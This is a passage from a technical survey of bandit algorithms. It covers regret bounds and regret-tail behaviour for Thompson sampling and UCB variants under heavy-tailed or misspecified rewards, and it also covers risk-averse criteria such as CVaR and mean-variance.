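Here D measures how far an arm's record is from a given mean (KL_inf is one example), and the factors C_n and c_n must grow more slowly than exponentially in n. For the good arm after its early loss, exp(−n KL_inf) is 0.23, while the actual chance under non-parametric Thompson sampling is 0.09.

The measure D must also suit the class of rewards. It must be zero for any target at or below the arm's mean and rise continuously as the target increases above the mean, and lowering the target must reduce it by a definite amount. For an inferior arm, the value of D computed from observed rewards must rarely fall much below its true value. The probability that n rewards have a divergence above x from their own true mean must be at most exp(−nx), up to a factor polynomial in n.

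The last condition limits the expected delay from a bad start, much as for IMED. The wait after a bad start is about exp(nx) rounds, which the low probability of that start roughly cancels, and the proof uses a slightly lower target to make the total expected wait finite. Gaussian Thompson sampling with an assumed variance of 1 lacks this balance on the good arm, where an early loss of 50 has a probability of about 1% but the exponent for the wait is about 106.

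When these conditions hold, the expected number of pulls of an inferior arm is at most

(1 + c) ln T / D(F_k, μ*) + o(ln T)

for any fixed c > 0. If D is KL_inf, this matches the lower bound. The terms in o(ln T) depend on the problem and can be large, and Baudry and colleagues leave worst-case bounds for non-parametric classes to future work.

Their proofs cover a modified algorithm, TS*, which compares each arm's draw with the highest observed average instead of with the other arms' draws. The learner then picks at random from the leading arm and any other arms whose draws reach that average. In the early-loss example, this halves the chance of choosing the good arm, from 0.094 to 0.047.

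In simulations of 5,000 rounds, the original algorithm and the modified one, TS*, had nearly the same regret on coin-flip and Gaussian rewards. For rewards spread between 0 and 1, a run of non-parametric TS* took about 75 milliseconds on one of the easier problems, compared with 496 for the original. TS* is faster because it draws no weights for the leading arm, which has the most observations.

### A moment bound instead of a maximum reward

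Baudry and colleagues also give an algorithm for rewards with no maximum, h-NPTS. The designer must know a convex function h that grows faster than some power of x above 1, and a number B such that every arm satisfies

E[h(|X − μ|)] < B.

With h(x) = x², this bounds the variance. The learner treats the arm with the highest observed average, μ̂*, as a candidate and checks every other arm as follows.

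1. If the arm's observed rewards violate the moment bound, make the arm a candidate.
2. Otherwise, draw Dirichlet weights for its rewards and one artificial reward x.
3. Make the arm a candidate if some x ≥ μ̂* would raise the weighted mean to at least μ̂* while keeping the weighted moment within B, apart from a small allowance γ.

The algorithm then pulls a candidate at random. The artificial reward no longer has a fixed value, so the moment bound limits how optimistic the learner can be. The algorithm is fast because step 3 uses a closed formula. MED (Minimum Empirical Divergence), which computes the pull probabilities directly from KL_inf, was about 1,000 times slower on one problem with 500 rounds.

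For every c > 0 and γ > 0, the expected number of pulls of an inferior arm is at most (1 + c) ln T / Λ_γ + o(ln T), where Λ_γ approaches KL_inf as γ shrinks to zero. The theorem also requires E[h(|X|)^(2+δ)] to be finite for some δ > 0 and the means to have a known lower bound, although Baudry and colleagues note that the algorithm does not use these assumptions.

The choice of B has a large effect when losses are rare. The good arm has a variance of about 2.6, so B = 3 is valid. After the early loss, its observed variance is 234, which automatically makes it a candidate. The learner then pulls it in half of the rounds. If no other loss occurs, its average overtakes the rival's after about 190 rounds, which adds about 42 to the regret.

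The same value of B works badly for the risky arm, whose variance is about 1,001. Once the arm has lost 1,000, its observed variance stays above 3 for any realistic number of pulls. The arm therefore remains a candidate, and the learner pulls it in at least half of the remaining rounds. If the safe arm is the only alternative, regret grows by at least 0.25 per round.

A valid variance bound increases exploration of other arms. Suppose the bound B is 1,200, the learner must also learn the safe arm's reward, and the risky arm has not yet produced a loss. After 1,000 pulls, the safe arm is still a candidate in about 81% of rounds, because a variance of 1,200 allows for a rare large gain that has not yet appeared.

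Baudry and colleagues tested h-NPTS on mixtures of Gaussians, usually with B set about 20% above the true value. h-NPTS performed about as well as Robust Dirichlet Sampling, a related algorithm from 2021, and clearly better on one problem. None of the test problems included rare large losses. Robust Dirichlet Sampling needs no scale or tail parameters, and Gupta and colleagues list its expected regret as order log T · log log T for sub-exponential rewards.

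### KL_inf-UCB and infinite variance

Agrawal, Juneja and Koolen (2021), in *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, assume only that E|X|^(1+ε) ≤ B for known ε and B, the same kind of moment bound that Robust UCB needs. Their algorithm, KL_inf-UCB, considers every distribution in this class that is close enough to an arm's record, and uses the highest mean among them as the arm's index. A distribution G is close enough in round t if

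N_i · KL(F̂_i, G) ≤ ln t + 2 ln ln t + 2 ln(1 + N_i) + 1.

The algorithm then pulls the arm with the highest index. In expectation, it pulls an inferior arm at most ln T / KL_inf + O((ln T)^(2/3)) times, so it attains the optimal constant even when the variance is infinite. As with other algorithms tuned for expected regret, the tail of its regret has to be analyzed separately.

With ε = 1 and B = 1,001, KL_inf for the risky arm is about 0.00014, which gives about 7,400 ln T pulls, some 40% more than with a known maximum reward of 1, because the learner must also allow for a rare large gain. The regret is about 3,700 ln T, compared with a guarantee of 64,000 ln T for Robust UCB. Agrawal and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals always lie inside those of the truncated mean, and they report much lower regret than Robust UCB in simulations.

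The drawback is that recalculating the indices after every reward takes computing time of order T² over a run. Agrawal and colleagues reduce this to order T log log T by pulling the chosen arm in batches proportional to its number of previous pulls. Setting the batch size to 10% of the previous pulls raises the leading term of the regret bound by 10%.

### Which guarantees cover power-law losses

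Suppose the probability of a loss above x falls like x^(−α), with α above 1 so that the mean is finite. The table shows which values of α each frequentist guarantee covers, for h-NPTS with h(x) = x^m and m above 1.

| Algorithm | Random draws | Must know | Power-law losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-parametric Thompson sampling | Yes | Largest reward | None |
| IMED | No | Largest reward | α above 1, on inferior arms only |
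| h-NPTS | Yes | m and B | α above 2m |
| KL_inf-UCB | No | ε and B | α above 1 + ε |

h-NPTS requires lighter tails than its moment bound suggests. If a designer bounds the variance (m = 2), the theorem covers only losses with α above 4. A designer who expects α = 3 has to bound a moment of order between 1 and 1.5 instead. Baudry and colleagues need the higher moments to show that an arm's observed rewards violate the bound only a finite number of times on average. With heavier tails, new losses might keep making a bad arm a candidate.

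The theorem for h-NPTS requires m to be above 1, so it does not cover losses with infinite variance. This rules out the insurer's two types of policy, which have tail indices of 1.5 and 2. IMED's theorem does not cover them either, because the better policy also has power-law losses. KL_inf-UCB covers them if ε is below 0.5 and B is valid.

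## Why large regret is more likely than the average suggests, and how to reduce it

The guarantees for non-parametric Thompson sampling, IMED and KL_inf-UCB all bound expected regret, which does not rule out rare runs with very large regret. The regret distribution can have a heavy tail even when every reward is Gaussian.

Suppose two arms have Gaussian rewards with variance 1 and means of 0.5 and 0. Fan and Glynn report that the regret of both Thompson sampling and UCB is usually close to (2/Δ) ln T, with an approximately normal spread whose variance is (8/Δ²) ln T. For Δ = 0.5 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, that is a regret of about 55 with a standard deviation of 21. If regret followed that normal distribution exactly, it would exceed 200 with a probability of about 3 in a trillion. The actual chance of regret close to 500,000, the largest possible value, is tens of thousands of times higher.

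### How one bad reward can ruin a run

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the learner knows that the rival's mean is 0. The learner runs Gaussian Thompson sampling with the correct variance and starts by pulling the best arm once. If the reward is X, the next posterior sample for that arm comes from N(X, 1) and exceeds the rival's mean with probability Φ(X).

Imagine for a moment that the best arm's mean were also 0. Then Φ(X) would be equally likely to take any value p between 0 and 1, and the probability that the learner stays away from the arm for the next T rounds would be

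∫₀¹ (1 − p)^T dp = 1/(T + 1).

The arm's actual mean of 0.5 makes very low rewards less common. A reward near x is exp(0.5x − 0.125) times as likely as with a mean of 0. In runs where the learner doesn't play the arm for a million rounds, the first reward is typically around −4.9, so this factor is about 0.08. The probability of such a run is therefore about 8 × 10^−8, or one in 13 million. The factor shrinks as T grows, but more slowly than any power of T, so the probability falls roughly like 1/T.

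These runs add only about 0.04 to the expected regret, and a simulation of a thousand runs would almost certainly include none of them.

Overrating the inferior arm is a much smaller danger here. If the learner has to estimate that arm's mean, the probability that the arm's average over 1,000 pulls is 0.5 too high, enough to match the best arm's mean, is about 10^−56. A learner can overrate an arm with rare large losses for much longer, as happened with the risky arm that pays 1 or −1,000.

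### The change-of-measure argument

Fan and Glynn prove that regret has a heavy tail under every algorithm whose expected regret attains the exact Lai–Robbins constant on all problems in a one-parameter exponential family, so heavy tails are not limited to Thompson sampling or to the first reward. Thompson sampling meets this condition for Gaussian rewards with known variance, as does UCB with suitably chosen margins.

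The proof compares the real problem with an imaginary one. The steps below are for two Gaussian arms with variance 1 and gap Δ.

1. Replace the best arm with one whose mean is m below the rival's. The rival is now the better arm.
2. In this imaginary problem, an optimal algorithm pulls the replaced arm about 2 ln T/m² times and spends almost all other rounds on the rival.
3. In the real problem, the best arm can produce the same rewards through bad luck. Each pull multiplies the probability by about exp(−(m + Δ)²/2), where the exponent is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the imaginary arm to the real one.
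4. The algorithm chooses arms only from past rewards, so after this bad luck it neglects the best arm just as it would in the imaginary problem.
5. Combining the number of pulls with the factor per pull gives a probability of about T^(−((m+Δ)/m)²).

The proof works for any m. If m equals Δ, the probability is about T^(−4). It rises to T^(−2.25) for m = 2Δ and T^(−1.21) for m = 10Δ, and approaches T^(−1) as m grows. A disaster is therefore most likely to come from a few extremely bad rewards, as in the example with one reward of −4.9.

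The probability of large regret is a power of T because an optimal algorithm stops pulling an arm after a number of pulls proportional to ln T, and the chance that all of those pulls return poor rewards falls exponentially in ln T.

Markov's inequality shows that the tail can't be heavier than this. If the expected regret is C ln T, the probability of regret above x is at most C ln T/x. For Gaussian rewards, Fan and Glynn's theorem combines the two bounds. If N₂(T) is the number of pulls of the second-best arm, then

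ln P(N₂(T) > x) / ln x → −1

as T grows, for all x between T^γ and (1 − γ)T, where γ is any fixed number between 0 and 1. The limit only determines the power of x, so it allows extra factors such as the 0.08 above. Apart from the cut-off at T, the tail resembles that of a Cauchy distribution, which is so heavy that the distribution has no mean.

Fan and Glynn also prove that when regret is large, the averages of the inferior arms are usually still close to their true means, so the error is in the estimate of the best arm. With more than two arms, the algorithm settles on the third-best arm only if the two better ones both return unusually low rewards, and the probability of this falls like 1/x² for Gaussian rewards. The two best arms therefore determine the regret tail, although every inferior arm adds to the expected regret.

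Fan and Glynn use the same reasoning to give a new proof of the Lai–Robbins bound. An algorithm that pulled inferior arms less often than the bound allows would have a regret tail heavier than 1/x on some problem, and its expected regret on that problem would grow as a power of T.

### The variance of regret

A tail of 1/x barely affects the average but dominates the higher moments. If P(R > x) is about 1/x up to a cut-off of T, then for any power p above 1

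E[R^p] = ∫ p x^(p−1) P(R > x) dx ≈ p/(p − 1) · T^(p−1).

Fan and Glynn prove a matching lower bound. For Gaussian rewards and every optimal algorithm, the p-th moment of regret eventually exceeds T raised to any power below p − 1. The second moment therefore grows almost in proportion to T, much faster than the (ln T)² growth that typical runs suggest.

In the million-round example, typical runs have a mean squared regret of about 3,500. The one-in-13-million runs add about 19,500 to the overall mean, because each has a squared regret of 250 billion. A few thousand simulated runs would probably include none of these, so the variance across them would be misleadingly small.

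### When the tail is lighter than 1/x

The exponent reaches −1 only if the imaginary arm can be so bad that the gap between the two real arms hardly matters. Let d(z, μ) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution with mean z to the one with mean μ. For a best mean μ₁ and a second-best mean μ₂, the general exponent is −ρ, where

ρ = inf { d(z, μ₁)/d(z, μ₂) : z < μ₂ }.

Fan and Glynn call a family discrimination equivalent if ρ = 1 for every pair of means. Gaussian rewards have this property, and so do most continuous families whose left tail is lighter than exponential. The table gives ρ for some families.

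| Rewards | Best arm and rival | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, known variance | Any two means | 1 |
| 0 or 1 | Means 0.5 and 0.4 | 1.36 |
| Minus an exponential delay | Mean delays 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Minus an exponential delay | Mean delays 1 and 1.1 | 1.1 |

These exponents are exact for KL-UCB. For any other optimal algorithm, including Thompson sampling, the tail is at least this heavy.

When rewards are 0 or 1, the worst start is a run of n zeros from the best arm. This has probability (1 − μ₁)^n, and an optimal algorithm recovers after roughly (1 − μ₂)^(−n) rounds, so ρ = ln(1 − μ₁)/ln(1 − μ₂). Fan and Glynn's simulations over 5,000 rounds, with means of 0.5 and 0.4, agree with the predicted ρ of 1.36.

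Exponential delays lead to a lighter regret tail than Gaussian rewards, even though their loss tail is heavier, because the algorithm uses the right model. If long delays are common, a very long one is weaker evidence against an arm, so the algorithm returns to the arm sooner. This advantage disappears as the difference between the two best means shrinks, because ρ then approaches 1 in every family.

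### Assuming too small a variance

How long a bad spell lasts depends on the variance the algorithm assumes, but how likely it is depends on the true variance. Suppose Gaussian Thompson sampling assumes variance σ² when the true variance is σ₀², and the best arm's true mean exceeds its rival's by Δ. If the best arm's average is m below the rival's after n pulls, the algorithm avoids the best arm for about exp(nm²/(2σ²)) rounds. The probability of such an average is about exp(−n(m + Δ)²/(2σ₀²)). When m is large relative to Δ, the probability of avoiding the best arm for T rounds is about T^(−σ²/σ₀²).

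Fan and Glynn prove that for Gaussian UCB with two arms, the exact exponent of the regret tail is −σ²/σ₀², where σ² is the assumed variance and σ₀² is the true variance. If the true variance is larger, the expected number of pulls of the inferior arm eventually exceeds T^r for every r below 1 − σ²/σ₀². For example, if the algorithm assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 4, the probability that regret exceeds x falls only like x^(−1/4), and expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^0.75.

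They state the result formally for UCB. They say it also holds for Thompson sampling with Gaussian priors, and that this can be proved using laws of large numbers from their earlier work.

The single-reward example shows roughly how large the effect on Thompson sampling is. With a gap of 0.5 and a true variance of 4, the first reward has about a 0.4% chance of keeping the learner away from the best arm for a million rounds. That is about 50,000 times the chance when the learner assumes the correct variance. These runs alone add about 1,900 to the expected regret, compared with a typical regret of 55 when the assumed variance is correct.

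In Fan and Glynn's simulations, the arms had means of 0.1 and 0, UCB used an assumed variance of 1, and the true variance ranged from 1 to 4. The frequency of runs in which UCB chose the inferior arm in at least 80% of the rounds approached the predicted power of T in each case. A more general version of their theorem shows that, with two arms, the exponent depends only on the best arm's reward distribution and the inferior arm's mean, so underestimating the inferior arm's variance does not make the regret tail heavier.

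That version also covers non-Gaussian rewards, such as those of the good arm that pays 1 with probability 0.999 and −50 otherwise. Against a rival at 0.5, UCB with an assumed variance of 1 has an exponent of only about −0.005. After a loss on the first pull, UCB would need about e^1,275 rounds to return to the arm, so running longer does not reduce the probability of a disaster over any realistic horizon. Failing to account for a rare large loss is a far worse misspecification than assuming a Gaussian variance that is four times too small.

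Dependence between rewards has a similar effect, even if the assumed variance is correct. Suppose each Gaussian reward carries over a fraction β of the previous reward's deviation from the mean, so bad results tend to cluster. Fan and Glynn show that under Gaussian UCB, the probability that regret exceeds x then falls no faster than x^(−(1−β)/(1+β)), which is x^(−1/3) for β = 0.5.

They find the same when rewards are 0 or 1. For arms with means of 0.8 and 0.7, the exponent is −1.34 if the rewards are independent, but −0.58 if the best arm's reward is 1 with probability 0.875 after a 1 and 0.5 after a 0.

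### The regret tail without a parametric model

When the learner assumes only a moment bound, the regret tail can be lighter than 1/x on some problems. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, write out the lower bound for an arbitrary class of reward distributions. If an algorithm attains the KL_inf limit on every problem in the class, its tail falls no faster than x^(−ρ), with

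ρ = inf { KL(G, F₁)/KL_inf(G, μ₂) : G in the class, mean of G below μ₂ }.

Here F₁ is the best arm's distribution and G is the imaginary arm that replaces it.

For the class with E|X|^(1+ε) ≤ B, they give an example where B = 1 and the best arm always pays 1. This arm can't have an unlucky start because its rewards never vary. Any G with a lower mean must sometimes produce a reward other than 1, so KL(G, F₁) is infinite. KL_inf stays bounded, so ρ is infinite and the lower bound disappears.

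One such arm is enough to show that the class is not discrimination equivalent, but this doesn't protect the other problems in the class. The class of rewards within a known interval is not discrimination equivalent either, and the arm that pays 1 or −50 shows how little this can help. Panda and Agrawal prove that if the learner knows a finite list of possible rewards, the exponent of KL_inf-UCB is exactly −ρ. If the list is −50, 0.5 and 1, and the other arm always pays 0.5, then ρ is ln(0.001)/ln(0.0098), or about 1.49. Here 0.001 is the good arm's loss probability, and 0.0098 is the loss probability that would lower its mean to 0.5.

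Non-parametric Thompson sampling shows where this number comes from. If the good arm's first k rewards are all −50, a draw for that arm exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.0098^k, so the learner takes about 102^k rounds on average to try it again. One initial loss has a probability of one in a thousand and keeps the learner away for about 100 rounds, while two in a row have a probability of one in a million and keep it away for about 10,400. If the rival arm's reward is 0.9 instead of 0.5, ρ falls to 1.11.

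For KL_inf-UCB under a moment bound, Panda and Agrawal prove that the probability of regret exceeding x is at most about 1/x. When x is at least a small power of T, this already follows from logarithmic expected regret and Markov's inequality. Their theorem adds a bound for smaller values, such as x = (ln T)², and a steeper exponent for the third-best arm and below. They don't prove that the tail is ever lighter than 1/x under a moment bound, and they leave closing the gap to future work.

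They also leave the regret tail of Thompson sampling to future work, but part of the answer follows from proved results. Non-parametric Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal for bounded rewards, so the lower bound on the tail applies to it. Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of about 1/x on the probability that regret exceeds x. In the example with the rival at 0.5, the tail's exponent therefore lies between −1.49 and −1. A sharper upper bound would need its own proof.

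The general formula also applies to Gaussian arms with unknown variance. Let G be a Gaussian with a mean below μ₂ and a variance close to zero. This corresponds to a run in which the best arm's first rewards are low and close together, the same kind of start that makes the Jeffreys prior fail. As the variance of G shrinks, both divergences grow at the same rate, so ρ = 1, and even a prior that gives optimal expected regret can't make the tail lighter than 1/x.

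### Paying for a lighter tail with more exploration

Fan and Glynn reduce the tail of UCB by multiplying its exploration by 1 + b, for some b above 0 that the designer chooses. For Gaussian rewards, the margin after n pulls becomes approximately

√(2(1 + b)σ² ln t/n).

The probability of regret above x then falls at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)), and expected regret rises by a factor of 1 + b. With b = 1, the typical regret of 55 in the first example roughly doubles, while the probability of a disaster falls from about 1/T to about 1/T². In simulations over 7,000 rounds with b up to 0.75, the tail exponents were close to those predicted.

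No algorithm can get this protection with a smaller increase in expected regret. Fan and Glynn prove that if the probability of regret proportional to T falls at least as fast as T^(−(1+b)) on every problem in a class, then expected regret is at least (1 + b) times the Lai–Robbins limit for large T.

For Gaussian rewards, the change is equivalent to assuming a variance of (1 + b)σ². UCB then keeps logarithmic regret for any sub-Gaussian rewards with a variance factor up to that value. If the designer assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 4, b = 3 is enough. For the arm that can lose 50, the smallest valid variance factor is about 188, so the same protection multiplies the regret bound by about 188. The designer also has to know roughly how large and how likely the loss is before choosing b.

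The corresponding change to Thompson sampling multiplies the variance of every draw by 1 + b. If Fan and Glynn's variance result carries over to Thompson sampling, as they say it does, the modified algorithm's regret tail has an exponent of −(1 + b) for Gaussian rewards.

Statisticians have also proposed wider draws to make ordinary confidence intervals valid. When an algorithm chooses arms adaptively, the arms' averages may not be normally distributed, so these intervals can be wrong. In *Stable Thompson Sampling*, Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025) inflate the posterior variance by a logarithmic factor and show that the averages become asymptotically normal, while regret rises by only a logarithmic factor.

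*Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* shows that standard confidence intervals are also valid under more general inflation. The multiplier must grow without limit as T increases, but more slowly than T/(ln T)². The expected number of pulls of an inferior arm is then at most of order

(M/Δ²) · (1 + ln(1 + TΔ²/M)),

where M is the multiplier. A slowly growing M therefore adds little regret. Since a fixed multiplier of M should give the tail an exponent of about −M, a growing one should make the tail lighter than any fixed power of x.

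### Exponentially small regret tails

A learner can make very large regret exponentially unlikely if it gives up logarithmic expected regret. One way is to set UCB's margin after n pulls to c/n for some large c, instead of a multiple of √(ln t/n). Arms with very few pulls then get a much wider margin.

Take two arms with variance factor 1 and gap Δ. The best arm is in danger only if its average plus its margin falls below the midpoint between the two means. Its average must then be at least Δ/2 + c/n too low, which has a probability of at most

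exp(−n(Δ/2 + c/n)²/2) ≤ exp(−cΔ).

The inequality follows from (a + b)² ≥ 4ab, and its right-hand side does not depend on n. A short unlucky start is therefore no more dangerous than a long one, whereas under ordinary UCB, short unlucky starts make the tail heavy.

The inferior arm's margin falls to Δ/4 after 4c/Δ pulls. The learner keeps pulling the arm after that only if the arm's average is at least Δ/4 too high or the best arm's index has fallen below the midpoint. The first of these has a probability of at most exp(−cΔ/8). Regret therefore stays below about 4c, except with probability at most

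T exp(−cΔ) + exp(−cΔ/8).

For a gap of 0.5, a million rounds and c = √T = 1,000, this probability is below 10^−27. If the true variance is 4, both exponents shrink by a factor of four and the bound rises to about 2 × 10^−7. Underestimating the variance now reduces the constant in the exponent, whereas under ordinary UCB it can make regret grow as a power of T instead of logarithmically.

The drawback is higher regret in ordinary runs. The learner pulls the inferior arm until its margin shrinks to about the gap Δ, which takes about c/Δ pulls. Typical regret is therefore close to c, so in this example it rises from 55 to about 1,000.

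A smaller c reduces regret on easy problems but increases worst-case regret. If the gap is about 1/c, the bound exp(−cΔ) is too weak to be useful, and the regret can be of order T/c. Setting c = T^(1/4) would reduce regret on easy problems to about T^(1/4) but allow regret of order T^(3/4) on hard ones. With c = √T, regret is of order √T on both, apart from logarithmic factors.

The wide margin also protects the good arm against an early loss, though not against a loss that has not happened yet. A loss of 50 lowers the average by about 51/n, far less than a margin of 1,000/n, so the learner that received −50 on the tenth pull immediately pulls the arm again.

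### Variance-inflated Thompson sampling

Zhu and Simchi-Levi (2025), in *Adaptive Variance Inflation in Thompson Sampling*, get a similar effect by changing one line of Gaussian Thompson sampling. They multiply the variance of each draw by a factor that depends on the round and the arm. They prove that the modified algorithm achieves the best possible worst-case rates for both expected regret and the decay of the regret tail. They describe the light regret tail as a form of safety.

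To see how such a factor works, suppose it is t/n in round t for an arm with n pulls. With an assumed variance of 1, the draw then comes from

θ ~ N(μ̂, t/n²).

The standard deviation of an arm's draw is √t/n, where t is the round and n is the number of times the arm has been pulled. This has the same form as the margin above. When the good arm averages −4.1 after ten pulls, the standard deviation is 1 in round 100 and 2 in round 400. The learner is more likely than not to have returned to the arm by round 400, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling with the same assumed variance would practically never return. The wider draws also make the learner try each inferior arm more often, until √t/n is comparable to the gap between that arm's mean reward and the best arm's, so regret grows roughly like √T even on easy problems.

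Zhu and Simchi-Levi also show that their algorithm tolerates a misspecified noise variance, and they extend it to arms with different unknown variances. The probability of a large error in any arm's final estimated mean falls quickly, as does the probability of recommending an arm much worse than the best. These guarantees matter when a trial is used to decide which treatment to adopt.

They describe the noise their theorems allow as heavy-tailed, but they mean sub-exponential noise. The theorems therefore cover bounded rewards with a rare large loss, but not losses that follow a power law. Even for bounded rewards, any such bound on regret must depend on the size of the large loss.

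The restriction matters for methods that use an ordinary average. A single loss of size L lowers the average by about L/n, so one loss larger than about √T can outweigh the margin √T/n. Suppose the best arm's losses exceed x with probability x^(−α). The first pull then produces such a loss with probability of about T^(−α/2), and the learner may not return to the arm during the run. The probability of large regret therefore again falls as a power of T. With α = 1.5 and a million rounds, it is about 3 in 100,000, some 400 times as high as for ordinary Thompson sampling in the Gaussian example. Using t/n to widen the draws has the same problem, apart from logarithmic factors.

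A truncated mean would reduce the influence of one huge loss, but the designer would need a moment bound and a new proof for the combined method. KL_inf-UCB has a regret tail bound of about 1/x for power-law losses, including those with infinite variance, if its moment bound is valid. For h-NPTS, Markov's inequality gives the same 1/x bound wherever expected regret is logarithmic, which requires α > 2. None of these results gives Thompson sampling a comparable frequentist bound for losses with infinite variance.

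## Thompson sampling for a risk measure instead of the mean

A lighter regret tail makes a learner more reliable at finding the arm with the highest mean, but that arm may still have rare large losses. To avoid such arms, the learner can rank all the arms by a risk measure instead of the mean. It draws a hypothesis from the posterior as before, calculates each arm's risk measure under that hypothesis, and pulls the arm with the best value.

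### Three ways to rank a risky arm

Suppose a risky arm pays 1 with probability 0.999 and −100 otherwise, while a safe arm always pays 0.5. The risky arm's mean is 0.899, so a learner that maximises the mean should choose it. Three common risk measures, defined below for a reward X with mean μ and variance σ², can reverse that choice.

- **Mean-variance:** ρμ − σ², where a larger ρ means more tolerance for risk.
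- **CVaR at level α:** the largest value, over all x, of x − E[max(x − X, 0)]/α. The best x is the α-quantile of the rewards, and the formula then gives the average reward in the worst fraction α of outcomes.
- **Entropic risk:** (1/γ) ln E[exp(−γX)], where lower values are better. The exponential gives large losses much more weight than small ones, and a larger γ increases that weight.

The worst 5% of the risky arm's outcomes are the 0.1% that lose 100 and another 4.9% that pay 1. Their average is (−0.1 + 0.049)/0.05, or −1.02.

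| Criterion | Risky arm | Safe arm | Better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.899 | 0.5 | Risky |
| Mean-variance, ρ = 50 | 34.8 | 25 | Risky |
| Mean-variance, ρ = 1 | −9.3 | 0.5 | Safe |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 0.80 | 0.5 | Risky |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −1.02 | 0.5 | Safe |
| Entropic risk, γ = 0.01 | −0.83 | −0.5 | Risky |
| Entropic risk, γ = 0.05 | 1.88 | −0.5 | Safe |

The safe arm is better when ρ is below about 25.5, α is below about 20%, or γ is above about 0.026, so the designer's choice of parameter matters as much as the choice of measure.

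Mean-variance also penalises large gains. An arm that pays 0.798 with probability 0.999 and 101.798 otherwise has the same mean and variance as the risky arm, so it gets the same score. Yet it never pays less than 0.798, which is also its 5% CVaR.

An older measure, value at risk, uses the quantile alone. At the 5% level, it is 1 for the risky arm, because the losses occur less than 5% of the time and so don't affect the quantile. Tan and colleagues add that value at risk can make a diversified portfolio look riskier than its parts, which is one reason finance prefers CVaR.

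Replacing the mean with CVaR doesn't make the losses easier to discover. The first loss takes 1,000 pulls on average to appear, and there is a 37% chance that none appears in the first 1,000 pulls. Until one appears, the observed CVaR and the observed mean are both 1.

An unseen loss also distorts CVaR much more than it distorts the mean. Tan and colleagues show that two distributions' CVaRs at level α can differ by at most 1/α times the area between their cumulative distribution functions. For the risky arm and an arm that always pays 1, that area is 0.101, which is also the difference between their means. Their 5% CVaRs differ by 2.02, which is 20 times as much and the most the bound allows.

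### Mean-variance with Gaussian rewards

Zhu and Tan (2020) present what they believe are the first Thompson samplers for risk-averse bandits in *Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Mean-Variance Bandits*. Their main algorithm, MVTS, assumes Gaussian rewards with unknown means and with unknown variances of at most 1. Like VarTS, it uses a normal-gamma posterior. Let n_i be the number of times arm i has been pulled, μ̂_i its average reward, and S_i the sum of squared deviations from that average. Each round has three steps.

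1. Draw a precision τ_i for each arm from a Gamma distribution with shape (n_i + 1)/2 and rate (S_i + 1)/2.
2. Draw a mean θ_i from N(μ̂_i, 1/n_i).
3. Pull the arm with the largest ρθ_i − 1/τ_i.

An exact posterior draw would use the variance 1/(τ_i n_i) in the second step. MVTS uses 1/n_i instead, which is large enough if the true variance is at most 1.

Zhu and Tan measure regret by the mean-variance of the whole sequence of rewards, so switching between arms has a cost of its own. For example, alternating between an arm that always pays 0 and one that always pays 1 produces a sequence with variance 0.25, although neither arm has any variance. Let arm 1 be the best arm, Δ_i the mean-variance gap of arm i, and G_i the largest difference between its mean and any other arm's. The expected regret of MVTS divided by ln T is then, in the limit, at most

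Σ_i max{2/(μ_1 − μ_i)², 1/h(σ_i²/σ_1²)} · (Δ_i + 2G_i²),

where h(x) = (x − 1 − ln x)/2 and the sum runs over the inferior arms.

Suppose ρ = 1, the best arm has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, and the other arm has mean 1 and variance 1. The first term in the maximum is 8 and the second is 1.2, so the learner pulls the other arm at most about 8 ln T times, or 110 times in a million rounds. If the other arm's mean were also 0.5, its mean-variance would be further from the best arm's, so the problem should be easier. But the first term would be infinite, and the theorem would give no bound. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits* (Chang, Zhu and Tan, 2020) states that its proof technique replaces the gap between the means with the gap between the mean-variances, which would avoid the infinite term.

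Zhu and Tan show that MVTS has the best possible order of regret only in extreme cases. When ρ is very large, the problem becomes ordinary reward maximisation. When ρ is close to zero, it becomes variance minimisation, and the regret has the right order if the arms' variances are also close together. For rewards of 0 or 1, they give a separate algorithm that draws each arm's success probability from a Beta posterior and also has logarithmic regret.

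In simulations with 15 Gaussian arms and 30,000 rounds, MVTS had much lower regret than MV-LCB, a confidence-bound algorithm, for every value of ρ between 0.001 and 1,000. None of the arms had rare large losses. On the risky arm, MVTS would badly underestimate the variance until the first loss, as VarTS does.

### A CVaR limit for Gaussian arms

Chang and colleagues study a problem in which the best arm is the one with the lowest mean loss among arms whose CVaR is at most a threshold τ. Arms with a higher CVaR are infeasible. Because they work with losses, high values are bad, and their CVaR level of 0.95 refers to the worst 5% of outcomes.

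A deceiver is an infeasible arm whose mean loss is no higher than the best feasible arm's. With a CVaR threshold of 0.5, the risky arm that pays 1 or −100 is a deceiver, because its CVaR of 1.02 makes it infeasible even though its mean loss is −0.899. A learner can reject other infeasible arms by their means alone, but it has to learn about a deceiver's tail to reject it.

The CVaR-TS algorithm draws a mean and a precision for each arm and calculates the arm's CVaR from them. Among the arms whose drawn CVaR is within the threshold, it pulls the one with the lowest drawn mean loss. If there are none, it pulls the arm with the lowest drawn CVaR. At the end of the run, it reports whether any arm seems to meet the threshold.

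Chang and colleagues give upper and lower bounds of order log T on how often the learner pulls an infeasible arm. An algorithm that performs well on every problem in the class must therefore keep trying infeasible arms, though less and less often. A per-round constraint would rule out these pulls because it applies to every choice.

The exact bounds are unreliable because they rest on a wrong formula for CVaR. For a Gaussian loss with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the 95% CVaR is μ + 2.06σ, but Chang and colleagues multiply μ by α/(1 − α), which is 19 at this level. This can reverse the ranking of two arms. An arm with mean loss 0 and standard deviation 1 has a CVaR of 2.06, while one with mean loss 0.1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a CVaR of 1.13. Their formula gives 2.06 and 2.93, which ranks the riskier arm as the safer one.

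As α approaches 1, the weight on σ grows without limit while the weight on μ stays at 1, so the mean has less and less influence on the learner's choices. They conclude instead that the problem becomes risk-neutral, because they use the same incorrect formula. Using the correct formula in the algorithm is easy, and the same method of proof would probably still give a logarithmic bound, with different constants.

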